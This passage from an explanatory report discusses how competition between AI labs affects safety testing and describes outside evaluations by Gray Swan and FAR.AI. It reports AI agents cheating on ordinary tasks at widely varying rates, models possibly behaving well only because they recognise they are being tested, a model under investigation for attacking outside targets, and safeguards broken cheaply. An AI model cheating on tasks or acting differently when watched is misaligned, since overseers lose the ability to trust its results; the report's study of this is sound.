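Competition could itself make safety harder to measure. If labs release models faster, models outgrow tests sooner and researchers have less time to build new ones. Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. It found low rates of misbehaviour but concluded that they were not substantial evidence either way, citing the short testing period and the model's awareness of being tested.

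More time would probably have helped Apollo design more realistic scenarios. It would also have helped AISI, which was still investigating whether the model attacked outside targets only when it thought they were simulated. But extra time doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still couldn't measure its time horizon reliably. A lab without rivals would eventually run into the same problems, so competition probably affects how soon tests fail more than whether they fail.

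Competition may also help pay for better tests. OpenAI obtained unpublished experimental data for its new biology tests that a poorer company might not have been able to get. The published record doesn't show whether such spending makes up for the faster pace of releases.

### Testing without a lab's permission

Once a model is on sale, an outsider can test it and publish the results without the lab's approval. The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of such results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It includes 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, and says it publishes every result.

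One of the benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

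In July, the research organisation FAR.AI had already found large differences between four companies' safeguards when it tested them under identical conditions, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each.

These results are evidence against the strongest version of the measurement explanation, that nobody can measure safety, because outsiders would then be unlikely to find such large differences between models on the same tests. They are also evidence against the idea that competition has turned good reports into mere advertising, because Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs with the best scores for publishing information, did well in both sets of tests.

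Outsiders can most easily test safeguards and visible behaviour. To find out how much a model knows about weapons, they would need a version without safeguards, which they usually can't get. They also can't test models that a lab keeps to itself. Keeping the questions private doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may partly reflect good behaviour under observation.

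Gray Swan isn't fully independent of the labs. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers them evaluations to cite in their model cards. OpenAI used its tests in the card for GPT-6 Astra, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. There is no sign that this affected the results, but outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly because the questions are private. FAR.AI found that the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, held up well, which gives some independent support to Gray Swan's good results for OpenAI.
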